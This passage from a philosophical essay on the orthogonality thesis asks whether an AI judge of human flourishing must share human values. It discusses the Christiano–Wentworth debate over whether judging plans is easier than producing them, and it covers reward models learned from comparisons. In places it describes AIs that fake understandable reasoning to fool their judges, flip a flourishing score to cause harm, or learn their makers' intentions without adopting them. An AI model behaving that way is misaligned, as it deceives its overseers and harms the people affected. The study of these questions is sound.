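Flourishing fits this picture only in part. Particularism about flourishing is easy to imagine, since solitude may help one person flourish and harm another. But it is hard to see how calling a life flourishing could evaluate it without implying that it was going well in some respect. Tact can be a fault in a witness who ought to speak bluntly, but flourishing doesn't seem to go from good to bad in the same way. So flourishing may be shapeless without being unsplittable. Shapelessness would be the more serious problem for an evaluator, because it would rule out replacing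 judgment with a neutral rule.

### Väyrynen on ordinary gaps in meaning

Most people in this debate assume that approval is part of what "courageous" means. One common reason is that the descriptive part of the meaning doesn't settle exactly which acts are courageous, and evaluation seems the obvious way to settle it. Väyrynen replies in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* that the meanings of many ordinary words also don't settle exactly what they apply to. For example, Amy may be tall for a ballerina and short for a basketball player, and the concept of a vehicle doesn't settle whether a Jeep in a war memorial breaks a rule against vehicles in the park.

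Words that combine several measurements leave more to context. Baldness depends on the number of hairs and where they are. A day of long, mild pain may be more or less painful than a day of short, severe pain, depending on how much weight the speaker gives to duration and intensity, and the meaning of "painful" does not determine those weights. Väyrynen thinks that courage is similar, because it depends on the danger, the value of the goal, the chance of success and the agent's fear. The word's meaning sets loose limits on how to combine these factors, and context has to determine the rest.

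People often draw on their moral views to settle what a word's meaning leaves open, but Väyrynen argues that the meaning does not require them to. Psychologists studying selfishness could set a standard for an experiment without deciding how much selfishness is wrong. Someone who recommends meeting terrorism with "focused brutality" may be misguided, but doesn't seem to misunderstand the word "brutality".

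According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, but they are equally reluctant to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. If approval were simply part of what the first sentence asserts, the denial and the question should not convey approval. This suggests that the word conveys approval in some other way, though defenders of the usual view have alternative explanations.

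Väyrynen's argument makes it more plausible that an evaluator could apply "courageous" or "brutal" without approving or disapproving of anything. But it doesn't explain where the evaluator would get its standard. Flourishing plausibly depends on health, friendship, freedom, achievement and much else, and knowing English isn't enough to work out how to weigh these against each other. Somebody has to choose the weights, and well-informed people will disagree about them. The evaluator's scores would then depend on a value judgment about the standard, even if its vocabulary expressed no approval.

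### Understanding an outlook without sharing it

McDowell's outsider fails partly because he makes no attempt to understand the people he is watching. McDowell wrote that there "need be no difficulty" about predicting a community's use of a word without sharing its admiration. Williams was more explicit, describing an "insightful observer" who can follow and anticipate a community's use of a concept without holding its values, as long as the observer can "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* compares this to what an anthropologist might do with the word "chaste". Similarly, an atheist from a devout family may know which jokes her grandmother would call blasphemous.

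Blomberg complains that nobody has explained clearly how imaginatively grasping an evaluation differs from accepting it. If both lead to the same verdicts, the natural place to look for the difference is in what people do. The atheist, for example, tells the jokes when her grandmother is out of the room. Somebody who thinks that evaluating always involves being moved could answer that the atheist is only predicting her grandmother's judgments and makes none of her own. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel drew a related distinction between judging how far something meets a standard and approving of the standard.

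If applying "flourishing" correctly required endorsing the outlook behind it, engineers could not build an evaluator of flourishing that was indifferent to flourishing. This would limit the recipe, but it wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis. In Armstrong's version, the human-level AI that ranks the outcomes already has the goal in question, so it would already endorse flourishing. A paperclip maximiser would not need the concept as part of its goal. The requirement would mainly be a problem for a machine that had to recognise flourishing in order to prevent it. Even there, experience counts against the requirement, since people who hate someone often know very well what would ruin that person's life.

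Williams thought that someone can apply a word like "flourishing" by understanding the outlook behind it from the inside, without sharing its values. If he is right, an evaluator's judgments would still involve values, because it could not replace "flourishing" with a neutral checklist, but the evaluator would not have to be motivated by those values.

An evaluator that follows the islanders' usage might still answer the wrong question. Elstein and Hurka distinguish the things people mean to apply a thick word to, which depend on what those people believe is good, from the things it really applies to, which depend on what is good. If the islanders have come to admire obedience above everything, the evaluator will give high scores to an island of obedient people, whether or not they really flourish. An observer can be excellent at following usage without being any good at judging whether people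 flourish.

Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society in which people use their thick concepts confidently and never ask whether their way of life is a good one. An observer could learn to predict their judgments almost perfectly. If one of them then began to wonder whether this was the right way to go on, the usage the observer had learned might change, because Williams thought that such reflection tends to disturb or replace traditional concepts. The observer's record of past judgments would not settle whether the doubter should keep the old concept or give it up.

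## The reply that an evaluator can know what people value without valuing it

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept that an evaluator of flourishing must understand people very well and still deny that it must share their values. What people value is a fact about people, and a machine could learn it much as it learns the melting point of steel. Defenders then have to explain how a machine could choose its actions using only such facts.

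### An agent made of factual questions

Yudkowsky's explanation on Arbital starts from David Hume's observation that statements about what is never seem to imply what ought to be. The fact that it is sunny doesn't imply that anyone should go outside, unless it is also better to be in the sun. Yudkowsky treats "better" as a ranking of outcomes or actions. People can find out whether it is sunny without using that ranking.

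Yudkowsky prefers to describe a paperclip maximiser as a machine that only answers factual questions about which actions would produce a lot of paperclips, and then acts on the answers. He avoids saying that it has its own ranking, with "more paperclips" in place of "better", because somebody will then ask why such a clever machine can't see that the human ranking is better justified. If the machine dismantles a person for the atoms, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the worth of human life, because that question plays no part in how it chooses. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence that human life lacks objective worth, and a person can believe in moral truths and still accept that such a machine is possible.

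The entry considers the objection that, by similar reasoning, it would be just as easy to build a brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. According to this objection, some process in a mind produces its arithmetic, and a different process would produce different answers. Yudkowsky replies that a designer can change which outcomes a machine ranks highest without affecting its predictions about the physical world. Wrong arithmetic would affect those predictions, so the machine might miscalculate how much steel it needs and soon run out.

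*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* objects that any agent pursuing a goal must rank values. Even a paperclip maximiser has to decide which experiments to run first. But it can rank them by how many extra paperclips it expects from each, which is another factual question. The essay also concedes that the final goal can remain "axiomatic", so it claims only to weaken the thesis.

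### From paperclips to flourishing

To extend this account to flourishing, the defender can replace "how many paperclips would result?" with "would informed people call this world flourishing?" Suppose a thousand adults, chosen at random, each received a full description of a possible future w and had a month to ask about it before judging whether the people in it flourish. The score U(w) is the share who would say yes. Nobody has to run this survey, because the machine predicts the result. If 870 of them would say yes to the island with the clinic, its score is 0.87. A machine could work this out without caring whether the islanders flourish.

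Most of the understanding is now in the predictor, and the evaluator is just a short instruction to ask about the panel and return the share of yes votes. But the designer had to choose who would be on the panel and how to combine their answers. Islanders might vote differently from foreigners, and teenagers differently from their grandparents. Counting votes also favours a future that nearly everyone finds acceptable over one that most people would love and a few would hate. "What would informed people say?" becomes a factual question only after someone has made these choices, and informed people would disagree about them too.

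The panel might also be wrong about who flourishes, as it would be if its members were islanders who admire obedience above everything. A machine that followed its vote would then be pursuing approval rather than flourishing. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* argues that human goals, unlike the goal of making paperclips, describe properties of the world whose details people have to discover. On that view, an agent with the goal of flourishing couldn't just decide what flourishing consists of, and would have to keep investigating after the vote. The defender can agree, because this applies only to an agent that already has the goal. A paperclip maximiser could make the same discoveries and use them to work out which of its plans people would try to stop.

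A genie that grants a wish in some horrible way might have understood the wish perfectly and had a different goal, though readers tend to assume that it misunderstood or was malicious. Knowing what its makers meant changes what a machine does only if they built it so that its choices depend on that knowledge. People overlook this condition when they argue, as they sometimes do, that a machine too stupid to know what its makers meant would be too stupid to be dangerous, while one clever enough to know would do as they meant. The makers have to build in this dependence while the machine is still too simple to understand the request, so they can't ask the finished superintelligence how to do it.

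### Nagel's anaemic animal

Critics of social science raised a similar worry long before anyone applied it to machines. They argued that nobody could study religion or public opinion without making value judgments, because the words needed to do so already contain such judgments. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel quotes a critic who thought a factual description of concentration camps would be a bitter satire if it avoided the word "cruelty". Nagel replied that the critics had confused characterising something with appraising it.

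Nagel gives the example of an investigator who concludes that an animal is anaemic, meaning that it has too few red blood cells. This takes some judgment, because the normal number varies with the animal's age and with altitude. Nagel calls it a characterising judgment, an estimate of how far a case meets a fairly clear standard. Saying that anaemia is undesirable is an appraising judgment. Nobody can consistently deplore an animal's anaemia without judging that the animal is anaemic, but an investigator can make the diagnosis without judging whether the condition is bad. An investigator breeding anaemic mice for an experiment might even be pleased by it.

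Nagel thinks "cruel" and "mercenary" work similarly, though they are vaguer and usually convey disapproval. He notes that physicists also convey disapproval when they call a pump inefficient. A sociologist deciding whether a community's attitude to its gods is mercenary may have to rely on a "total impression", without being able to give exact grounds. Characterising therefore doesn't require a neutral checklist, and an evaluator might be able to characterise lives as flourishing even if flourishing is shapeless. A follower of McDowell could answer that only people who share an outlook can form the right impression, but Williams's insightful observer seems to form it without sharing the outlook.

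The comparison with anaemia still makes the standard for flourishing seem clearer than it is. Nagel defines a characterising judgment as one that applies a commonly recognised and more or less clearly defined standard. Vets who disagree about whether a dog is anaemic can count its blood cells again, but people who disagree about whether a cheerful, idle population is flourishing may already agree about every detail of its life.

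Researchers can deal with this by including their definition in the claim. In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, Holroyd suggests that an economist who finds that higher income increases welfare should write that *if* welfare means X, higher income increases it. This stops other researchers from applying the result to a different idea of welfare. But Holroyd denies that it makes the science value-free, because the economist's values can still influence the choice of X. Someone studying social class, for example, might define it by the class people say they belong to, partly because that is easy to measure and partly out of respect for how people see themselves.

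A scientist can publish one finding for each definition of what people value and let readers choose among them. But if an agent has to build either a factory or a clinic, somebody must choose one definition before the evaluator can return a score.

### Putting a minus sign before the score

Suppose the designer has chosen a standard and somehow built an evaluator that applies it accurately, scoring futures from 0 to 100. The island government is now considering a third plan, a secret police force. The clinic has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a future that scores 70 and a 20 per cent chance of one that scores 40, so its expected score is 64. The factory has equal chances of 60 and 30, for an expected score of 45. The police force has a 90 per cent chance of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of 40, for an expected score of 13.

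An agent that maximises the expected score builds the clinic. If a programmer puts a minus sign before U, the expected scores become −64, −45 and −13. The largest is −13, so the agent sets up the secret police. The programmer hasn't changed the predictor or the evaluator, and the evaluator still accurately describes how well people would live under each plan.

A more perceptive evaluator helps both the well-meaning agent and the hostile one. If it gave the police state a 90 because of happy survey results, the well-meaning agent might set one up by mistake and the hostile agent would avoid doing so. Armstrong's list of possible goals includes that of an "anti-agent", whose only aim is to frustrate another agent's plans. He compares it to a vengeful person who ruins a dead enemy's country because the enemy would have hated it, and that kind of revenge requires knowing what the enemy loved.

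Accurate judgment therefore doesn't determine motive. If judging flourishing takes a great deal of understanding, an agent needs just as much to minimise it on purpose as to maximise it, and the two goals differ by a single symbol. This complexity may qualify the orthogonality thesis by making both goals harder to pursue than making paperclips, but it gives the good goal no advantage over the evil one. And the more work it takes to build an evaluator of flourishing, the more its builders have to lose if someone steals it.

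The argument assumes that somebody has already built the evaluator, so it does not show that building one is easy. The standard also remains just as controversial. If the designer equated flourishing with pleasure, the reversed agent would minimise pleasure, and people who think flourishing consists of achievement would say it had the wrong target. The evaluator must be accurate over the whole range of scores. One that is good at telling excellent futures from merely pleasant ones might be very bad at ranking terrible ones, and then it would be of little use to the hostile agent.

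The programmer also needs a separate score to reverse. Some minds may not have one, because judging an outcome good and wanting it are a single process in them. The thesis allows for this, since it concerns only which designs are possible. A programmer could also train another system to predict such a mind's verdicts, and then reverse the predictions.

### Whether Armstrong assumes his conclusion

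The Oracle in Armstrong's argument is there only to make a human-level AI more capable, so the argument need not be circular just because that AI already has goal G. Similarly, glasses can help a short-sighted traveller read the departure board without giving her the wish to catch a train.

The argument would beg the question against someone who denied that even a human-level AI could have goal G, but opponents of the thesis rarely deny this. People who expect a superintelligence to see that paperclips are pointless usually accept that a less intelligent mind could be obsessed with them.

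Some of Armstrong's separate arguments about human-level AIs go beyond copying the goals of real people. He imagines taking a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips", though he admits this is speculative. He also suggests merging AIs with different goals and giving them a way to negotiate a combined objective. He concludes that engineers could almost certainly give a human-level AI any goal that humans can comprehend.

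The Oracle doesn't extend what a human-level judge can understand, so the construction can't reach goals that only a superhuman mind could understand or check. Suppose G is the flourishing of minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a beetle's. A human-level judge couldn't tell whether such a mind was thriving or in torment, and a perfect forecast wouldn't help if the judge didn't know which parts of it mattered. The construction can assess human flourishing, but only as well as a human-level judge understands it. If the search produced a future so strange that wise people couldn't say whether anyone in it was flourishing, the combined system couldn't say either. It could ask the Oracle what it would decide after a thousand years of reflection, but relying on that answer would mean adopting a new standard.

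The construction may also fall short of full superintelligence, because the system could miss a brilliant plan that the human-level AI never asked about.

A reader of Armstrong's online draft suggested that an agent might need "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond a certain level, and that this ability might also lead every agent to the same goal. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but asked why anyone should expect it of philosophical ability when they wouldn't expect it of mathematical ability. The reader answered that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that the ultimate philosopher might find every goal arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Another commenter replied that an agent with a definite goal wouldn't get closer to it by dropping it for being arbitrary.

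The Oracle construction allows a further reply, because the part of the system that has the goal never becomes more intelligent. If great intelligence requires philosophical ability, the Oracle has that ability, and the human-level AI keeps asking it about paperclips. A critic would then have to argue that the ability gives the Oracle a goal of its own, which might stop it from answering honestly.

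### Moral internalism

So far the defender has assumed that an agent can know what is good without being motivated by it. Moral internalists think moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected. On the strong version Dung discusses, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some reason or motivation to do it.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) develops this into the "motivating belief objection" to the thesis. If some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, then a superintelligence must have some goals and can't have others. The objection is especially strong if there are objective moral truths for it to discover.

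Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the view that objective moral truths exist, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Fewer people probably hold both views than those figures suggest, because believers in objective moral truth are more likely to reject internalism. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

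Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate by themselves. A superintelligence might have other desires strong enough to override such beliefs, or it might never acquire them. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

*The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that a machine whose plans affected people couldn't avoid acquiring the motivating beliefs. People would try very hard to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict what they would do. To predict their actions in unfamiliar situations, it would have to understand the morals that guide them. If those morals reflect truths that motivate whoever understands them, the machine would change its plans. The essay describes this optimistic argument as motivated reasoning and notes that it could fail. For instance, implicit knowledge of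 moral truths might not motivate the machine, and a machine powerful enough to ignore people wouldn't need to predict their actions.

The argument is even stronger for an evaluator of flourishing. A paperclip maximiser might need only a crude understanding of people, but an evaluator that can tell a good island from a well-run prison must know what matters in human life.

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* presents evidence that people infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence, and this habit may explain some of the argument's appeal. It is a reason not to put much trust in the feeling that such an insightful machine would have to care, though it doesn't make the inference wrong.

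The defender can reply that predicting people requires knowing their moral beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. A historian can explain why an eighteenth-century slave trader felt no guilt by noting that he thought his trade was permissible, without learning any moral truth. Likewise, a machine that predicts how the imaginary panel of a thousand people would vote has made no moral judgment of its own, so internalism doesn't imply that it will have any motivation.

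That reply is weaker if the evaluator has to track what is really good even where the whole panel would be mistaken, because it would then seem to need moral knowledge. Dung argues that even moral knowledge wouldn't guarantee good behaviour, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. The usual challenge to internalism is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as apparently rational and strong-willed, seemingly making moral judgments while remaining indifferent to them. Strong internalists can accept that a professor could write excellent ethics papers and feel no inclination to behave well. They say the professor isn't sincerely judging that anything is wrong, and is perhaps only using the word as other people use it. They can likewise accept that a superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then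 kill everyone to make paperclips, but they would say the announcement wasn't sincere.

If so, an internalist can refuse to call the output of the reversed agent's evaluator "judgment", but that would not change the numbers or the case of the secret police.

An opponent of the thesis therefore needs the stronger claim that a system indifferent to people's welfare would get the numbers wrong. Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, offers some support. He suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, removing a system's moral responses might seriously damage its general intelligence. But Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence must be moral, and evidence about human brains may not apply to machines that learn differently.

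Dung's evidence for the other side comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Designers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward that isn't too rare, and some game-playing systems have become very good at moving in circles to collect points. But maximising points in a game takes much less understanding of people than judging whether they flourish. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If not, training a system to make people miserable might also make it worse at recognising their misery.

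## The reply that judging is easier than producing

Even an evaluator with no motives of its own has to be capable of judging the outcome. According to the capability argument, a judge of flourishing needs about as much intelligence as the agent it serves. Christiano and another alignment researcher, Jan Leike, hold a general view that would lower this requirement. They think that for most tasks people care about, judging a piece of work takes less ability than producing it.

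Both wanted to know whether people could hand over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, to systems that are better at it. They weren't defending the orthogonality thesis, but if they are right, an evaluator might understand human life well enough to recognise a good plan and still not be nearly intelligent enough to think of one.

### Papers, fraud and bugs

Christiano appeals to everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, adds that spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and that customers can choose between smartphones without knowing how to build one.

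Leike's main example is programming. Suppose a language model writes an entire code base with too many subtle bugs for a human reviewer to find. A second model generates a report that a certain line will fail on a certain input. A programmer can look at the line and confirm the bug much more easily than she could have found it. Leike also describes an experiment in which people found more flaws in a summary after reading AI-written critiques of it, though the effect was modest.

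He admits exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than checking whether a signature is yours. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples ranging from tasks that are easier to check than to do to tasks that are harder to check. Checking a finished Sudoku is much easier than solving it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people would take years, far longer than proposing it.

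The diet is hard to judge mainly because its effects take so long to appear. The recipe removes that delay because the predictor describes the effects in advance. An evaluator of flourishing would have an easier job than a nutritionist in this respect, but would still have to decide whether the life described was good.

### P and NP

Leike also appeals to the conjecture in computer science that P and NP are different classes of problems. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking it takes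 seconds.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can ignore the proposed proof and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, and therefore that some solutions are harder to find than to check. Nobody had published a proof of this conjecture by late November 2026, but that month Anthropic and OpenAI each proved what Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a central algebraic analogue of it.

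The conjecture supports the reply less than it seems to. The alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore implies only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. A programmer can write down the test for a Sudoku solution before anyone proposes one: each digit must appear once in every row, column and box. Nobody has a test like that for flourishing, and if flourishing is shapeless, nobody will find one that can be stated in neutral terms.

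Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, gives the example of choosing a fridge. He can't write down a test that only the best fridge for him, by his own long-term values, would pass. Even a mathematical proof that a particular fridge was best wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. He concludes that choosing a fridge is not in NP.

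A reader answered that choosing a fridge isn't a problem in the technical sense until somebody defines what counts as a solution. With a function that quickly scored any fridge, the shopper could just score them all and take the highest. In the recipe, that function is U. Complexity theory is relevant to how hard it is to find plans that score well once somebody has written U, but it doesn't help anyone write U.

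### Programs that halt and numbers with two factors

Wentworth also offers a case in which judging is harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

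The comparison is slightly unfair to the judge. The producer only has to write one program that halts, while the judge has to decide whether a program halts no matter which one is submitted. Some programs are easy to judge, such as one that just prints "hello".

Another participant in the discussion suggested a simpler example, the semiprime, which is the product of two primes. Somebody can produce one by multiplying 89 and 97 to get 8,633, but someone who sees only 8,633 has to search for the factors. A computer can multiply two primes with hundreds of digits almost instantly, but finding the factors from the result is very hard. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains that RSA encryption depends on this difficulty. Nobody has proved that factoring has to be hard, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 that they had found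 weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

If the producer hands over the two primes along with the number, the judge only has to check that they are prime and that they multiply to that number. Likewise, a programmer can give the judge a proof that a program halts. The judge's work therefore depends largely on what the producer must provide. An evaluator could demand that every plan for the island come with an explanation of why people would live well under it, and reject any plan whose explanation it couldn't follow. But the fridge example suggests a limit, because an explanation helps only a judge who can tell whether it assumes the right things about what people value.

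### Sending work back and asking for criticism

Christiano thinks the halting example shows only that borderline cases are hard to judge. Suppose he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and somebody brings one that measures 6.0000001 inches. He would need very precise instruments, and perhaps some philosophy, to decide whether it qualified, but he could ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if he asks for a program that halts and receives one whose behaviour depends on a deep question in mathematics, he can tell the programmer to try again.

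In a 2022 discussion of his idea for *a minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike argues that a judge can be strict about which proposals to accept. Accepting a bad proposal does more harm than rejecting a good one, because more computing power can always produce more proposals.

The island government could use the same method and send back any plan whose effects on the old were unclear. It couldn't do so forever, because rejecting every plan would leave the islanders without a clinic, and the evaluator has to be able to score that future too. Some choices are also only between strange futures, and there may be no equivalent of a taller pile of sand among them.

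Christiano's other answer is to use a second system as a critic. It is very hard to tell whether a long program has a security hole, but fairly easy to confirm one that somebody points out, if necessary by using it to break in. He looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone showed them where to look. An attacker normally has an advantage because he only has to hide one flaw, while the defender has to search everywhere, and a good critic removes much of that advantage.

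This could help an evaluator of flourishing a great deal. The evaluator might see nothing wrong with a governor who wins 97 per cent of the vote until a critic suggests asking what happens to the other 3 per cent. The evaluator can then put that question to the predictor and understand the answer, even though it would never have thought to ask.

### Flaws that nobody looks for

Wentworth replies that the easy cases are easy because nobody needs the judge to catch everything. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write one either if making an error carried the same penalty.

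Wentworth worries most about producers who are trying to fool the judge, because they will look for flaws that the judge can't see, even with help. Christiano had asked for examples of flaws that are hard to confirm even after somebody has pointed them out. Wentworth says that if there were many such flaws, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of examples proves little. Christiano thinks researchers can still investigate by looking for flaws that take one, ten, or a hundred hours to confirm, and by studying fields like computer security, where a successful attack eventually settles whether a flaw was real.

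Flaws can also go unnoticed when nobody intends to deceive. Wentworth says that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it should be in some way he had never thought to check. Because buyers don't check, manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. One reader replied that this shows only that judging is difficult. For judging to be harder than producing, the reader argued, it would have to be easier to build a better fridge from scratch than to notice what was wrong with the one in the shop. Christiano had made the same distinction in the 2022 discussion, writing that "recognition is not trivial" is different from "recognition is as hard as generation."

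Christiano's comparison is enough to answer the capability argument, because a judge who misses many things may still need much less intelligence than the agent does. But somebody who wants to build the machine also needs the evaluator to be good enough. Wentworth points out that a single property that is both essential and hard to check is enough to cause failure, such as whether a system's notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new cases in the same way as ours.

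Wentworth also argues that, among all possible ten-page proposals for making AI safe, those that look good and are good must be far rarer than those that merely look good, because they have to satisfy an extra, complicated condition. Another participant in the 2022 discussion illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If 2^200 proposals would look promising to a human reviewer and 2^100 of these would work, someone who picked a promising one at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of success.

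Christiano replied that the argument would apply equally to proposals written by people, and that it implies a better judge would barely help. Human authors don't pick at random from all the proposals that would sound convincing. Wentworth answered that human authors can inspect the thinking behind their own proposals, while an AI may think so differently from us that it could more easily fake reasoning we can follow than use it. So how the producer arrives at its plans matters more than the numbers.

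### "There is" and "for all"

Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between two kinds of condition. "There is a drug that cures this disease" is a "there is" condition, which one example can establish. Researchers may take decades to find the drug, but once they have it, others can test it. "Nothing important has been lost" is a "for all" condition, which one counterexample can refute but no single example can establish.

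Problems in NP are "there is" problems, such as whether there is a way to fill in a Sudoku grid. The security of a cipher is a "for all" condition, because the cipher has to withstand every attack, including those nobody has invented. One participant in the 2022 discussion guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher. Even then, they could not prove that AES was secure.

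Flourishing includes some "there is" conditions. An island where people flourish probably has a school, a doctor and somewhere to swim. But many of the conditions that separate a good island from a well-run prison are "there is no" conditions. On a good island, nobody stays in a marriage for fear of losing a job, and no child goes hungry in a home that looks respectable. No group suffers so that everyone else can be comfortable, and the islanders haven't given up something they would bitterly miss if they remembered it.

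Some of these are merely laborious to check. If the island has 4,000 inhabitants, the evaluator can ask the predictor about each of them, which a machine could do easily. It is much harder to check that nothing important has been lost, because nobody has a complete list of what is important. Yudkowsky's story of the burning building illustrates this.

The distinction also helps with a disagreement between two readers of Wentworth's post. One argued that judging whether a situation is good by your own values is much easier than creating a good one, which is why social reformers find it easier to see that something is wrong than to create better customs. The other replied that people are often unsure whether they were right to change jobs or move to another country. Both observations are plausible. A reformer can condemn a custom by pointing to one person it has ruined, but approving of a whole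 life requires considering everything that might be wrong with it and what the alternatives would have been.

A critic turns part of a "for all" problem into a "there is" problem, because the evaluator can check a specific flaw that the critic points out. It is harder to know what to conclude when the critic finds nothing. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 plans have a serious hidden flaw, and that the critic finds nine out of ten of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. It catches 450 bad plans and passes the other 50 along with the 500 sound ones, so about 9 per cent of the plans it passes are bad. If it finds only half of the flaws, a third of the plans it passes are bad. A critic that learned about human life from the same sources as the evaluator may also miss the same flaws that the evaluator does.

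### Choosing the best of 100 plans

An imperfect judge can still be very useful. Suppose the search gives the evaluator 100 plans for the island, and the true quality of each plan is an independent draw from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect judge always picks the best plan, which is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than one chosen at random.

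Now take a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation at all. Suppose that scores and quality are jointly normal, and that the scores also have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan's expected quality is then 0.6 times its score. The highest of the 100 scores is still about 2.5 on average, so the expected gain is

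0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5

This judge gets 60 per cent of the possible benefit without devising any of the plans. It has only about a 4 per cent chance of picking a plan that is worse than average. More plans would also make up for its poor judgment, but it would need roughly 40,000 to gain as much as the perfect judge gains from 100.

These figures assume that the judge is as reliable about extraordinary plans as about ordinary ones, and that nobody is tailoring the plans to its weaknesses. A powerful search might violate both assumptions just by looking for high scores. The example also measures average gain, which is not very reassuring if the worst plans are irreversible.

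Within those limits, the reply succeeds against the capability argument. The reply doesn't make the evaluator neutral, because "true quality" already assumes a standard. Wei lists agreement on what counts as a good solution among the conditions that make a task easy to check. Leike hopes machines will eventually do all the cognitive work of evaluation, so people can focus on expressing their preferences. But he doubts whether people have a good way to tell which economic policies are good.

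Suppose half of the islanders care most about security and half about freedom, and the two standards' scores for the 100 plans have a correlation of 0.6. A judge that applied the security standard perfectly would gain 2.5 by that standard but only 1.5 by the freedom standard, the same as the mediocre judge. Making it more intelligent wouldn't increase its gain by the freedom standard.

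## The reply that judgment can be learned from examples

An evaluator might need much less intelligence than the agent that uses it, but somebody still has to build it, and nobody knows how to write a formula for flourishing. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, described a possible way around this in a 2017 technical agenda. Programmers have little hope of writing a rule that identifies cats in pictures, but they can build a system that learns to identify them from examples. The researchers thought a machine might similarly learn what people value from training data.

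A rule that identifies cats by their whiskers and pointed ears fails when the cat is asleep with its head tucked in, and each correction leaves other cases uncovered, as happened with the wish about the burning building. Learning from examples removes the need for a complete list of rules, but people labeling examples of flourishing will disagree far more often than people labeling cats.

The MIRI researchers also warned that a machine could learn what its makers intended without adopting their goals, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction but still use contraceptives.

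### Learning from comparisons

Most people would struggle to give a possible future a mark out of 100, and one person's 70 might be another's 50. It is easier to say which of two futures is better. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a network that learns to score outputs from human or machine judgments, on comparisons. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

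P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each option a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. An option that is ahead by 1 point has a 73 per cent chance, which rises to 88 per cent with a 2-point lead and 95 per cent with a 3-point lead.

Suppose 100 islanders compare life with the clinic to life with the factory, and 73 prefer the clinic. Another 100 compare the factory with the secret police, and 88 prefer the factory. The scores that best fit these answers put the clinic about 1 point above the factory and the factory about 2 points above the secret police. The clinic is then about 3 points above the secret police, so the formula predicts that about 95 out of 100 islanders would prefer it, although nobody has asked them to compare the two. Only the differences between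 scores affect the predictions, so scores of 2, 1 and −1 give the same predictions as 102, 101 and 99.

A reward model can score new plans because it calculates each score from a description instead of looking it up in a table. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and adapt it to produce a score. For each comparison, the training program calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. The penalty is 0.05 if that probability was 95 per cent, 0.69 if it was 50 per cent, and 3.0 if it was only 5 per cent. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty slightly smaller. Because the same weights score every description, a comparison between the clinic and the factory also slightly changes the score of a plan for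 a ferry.

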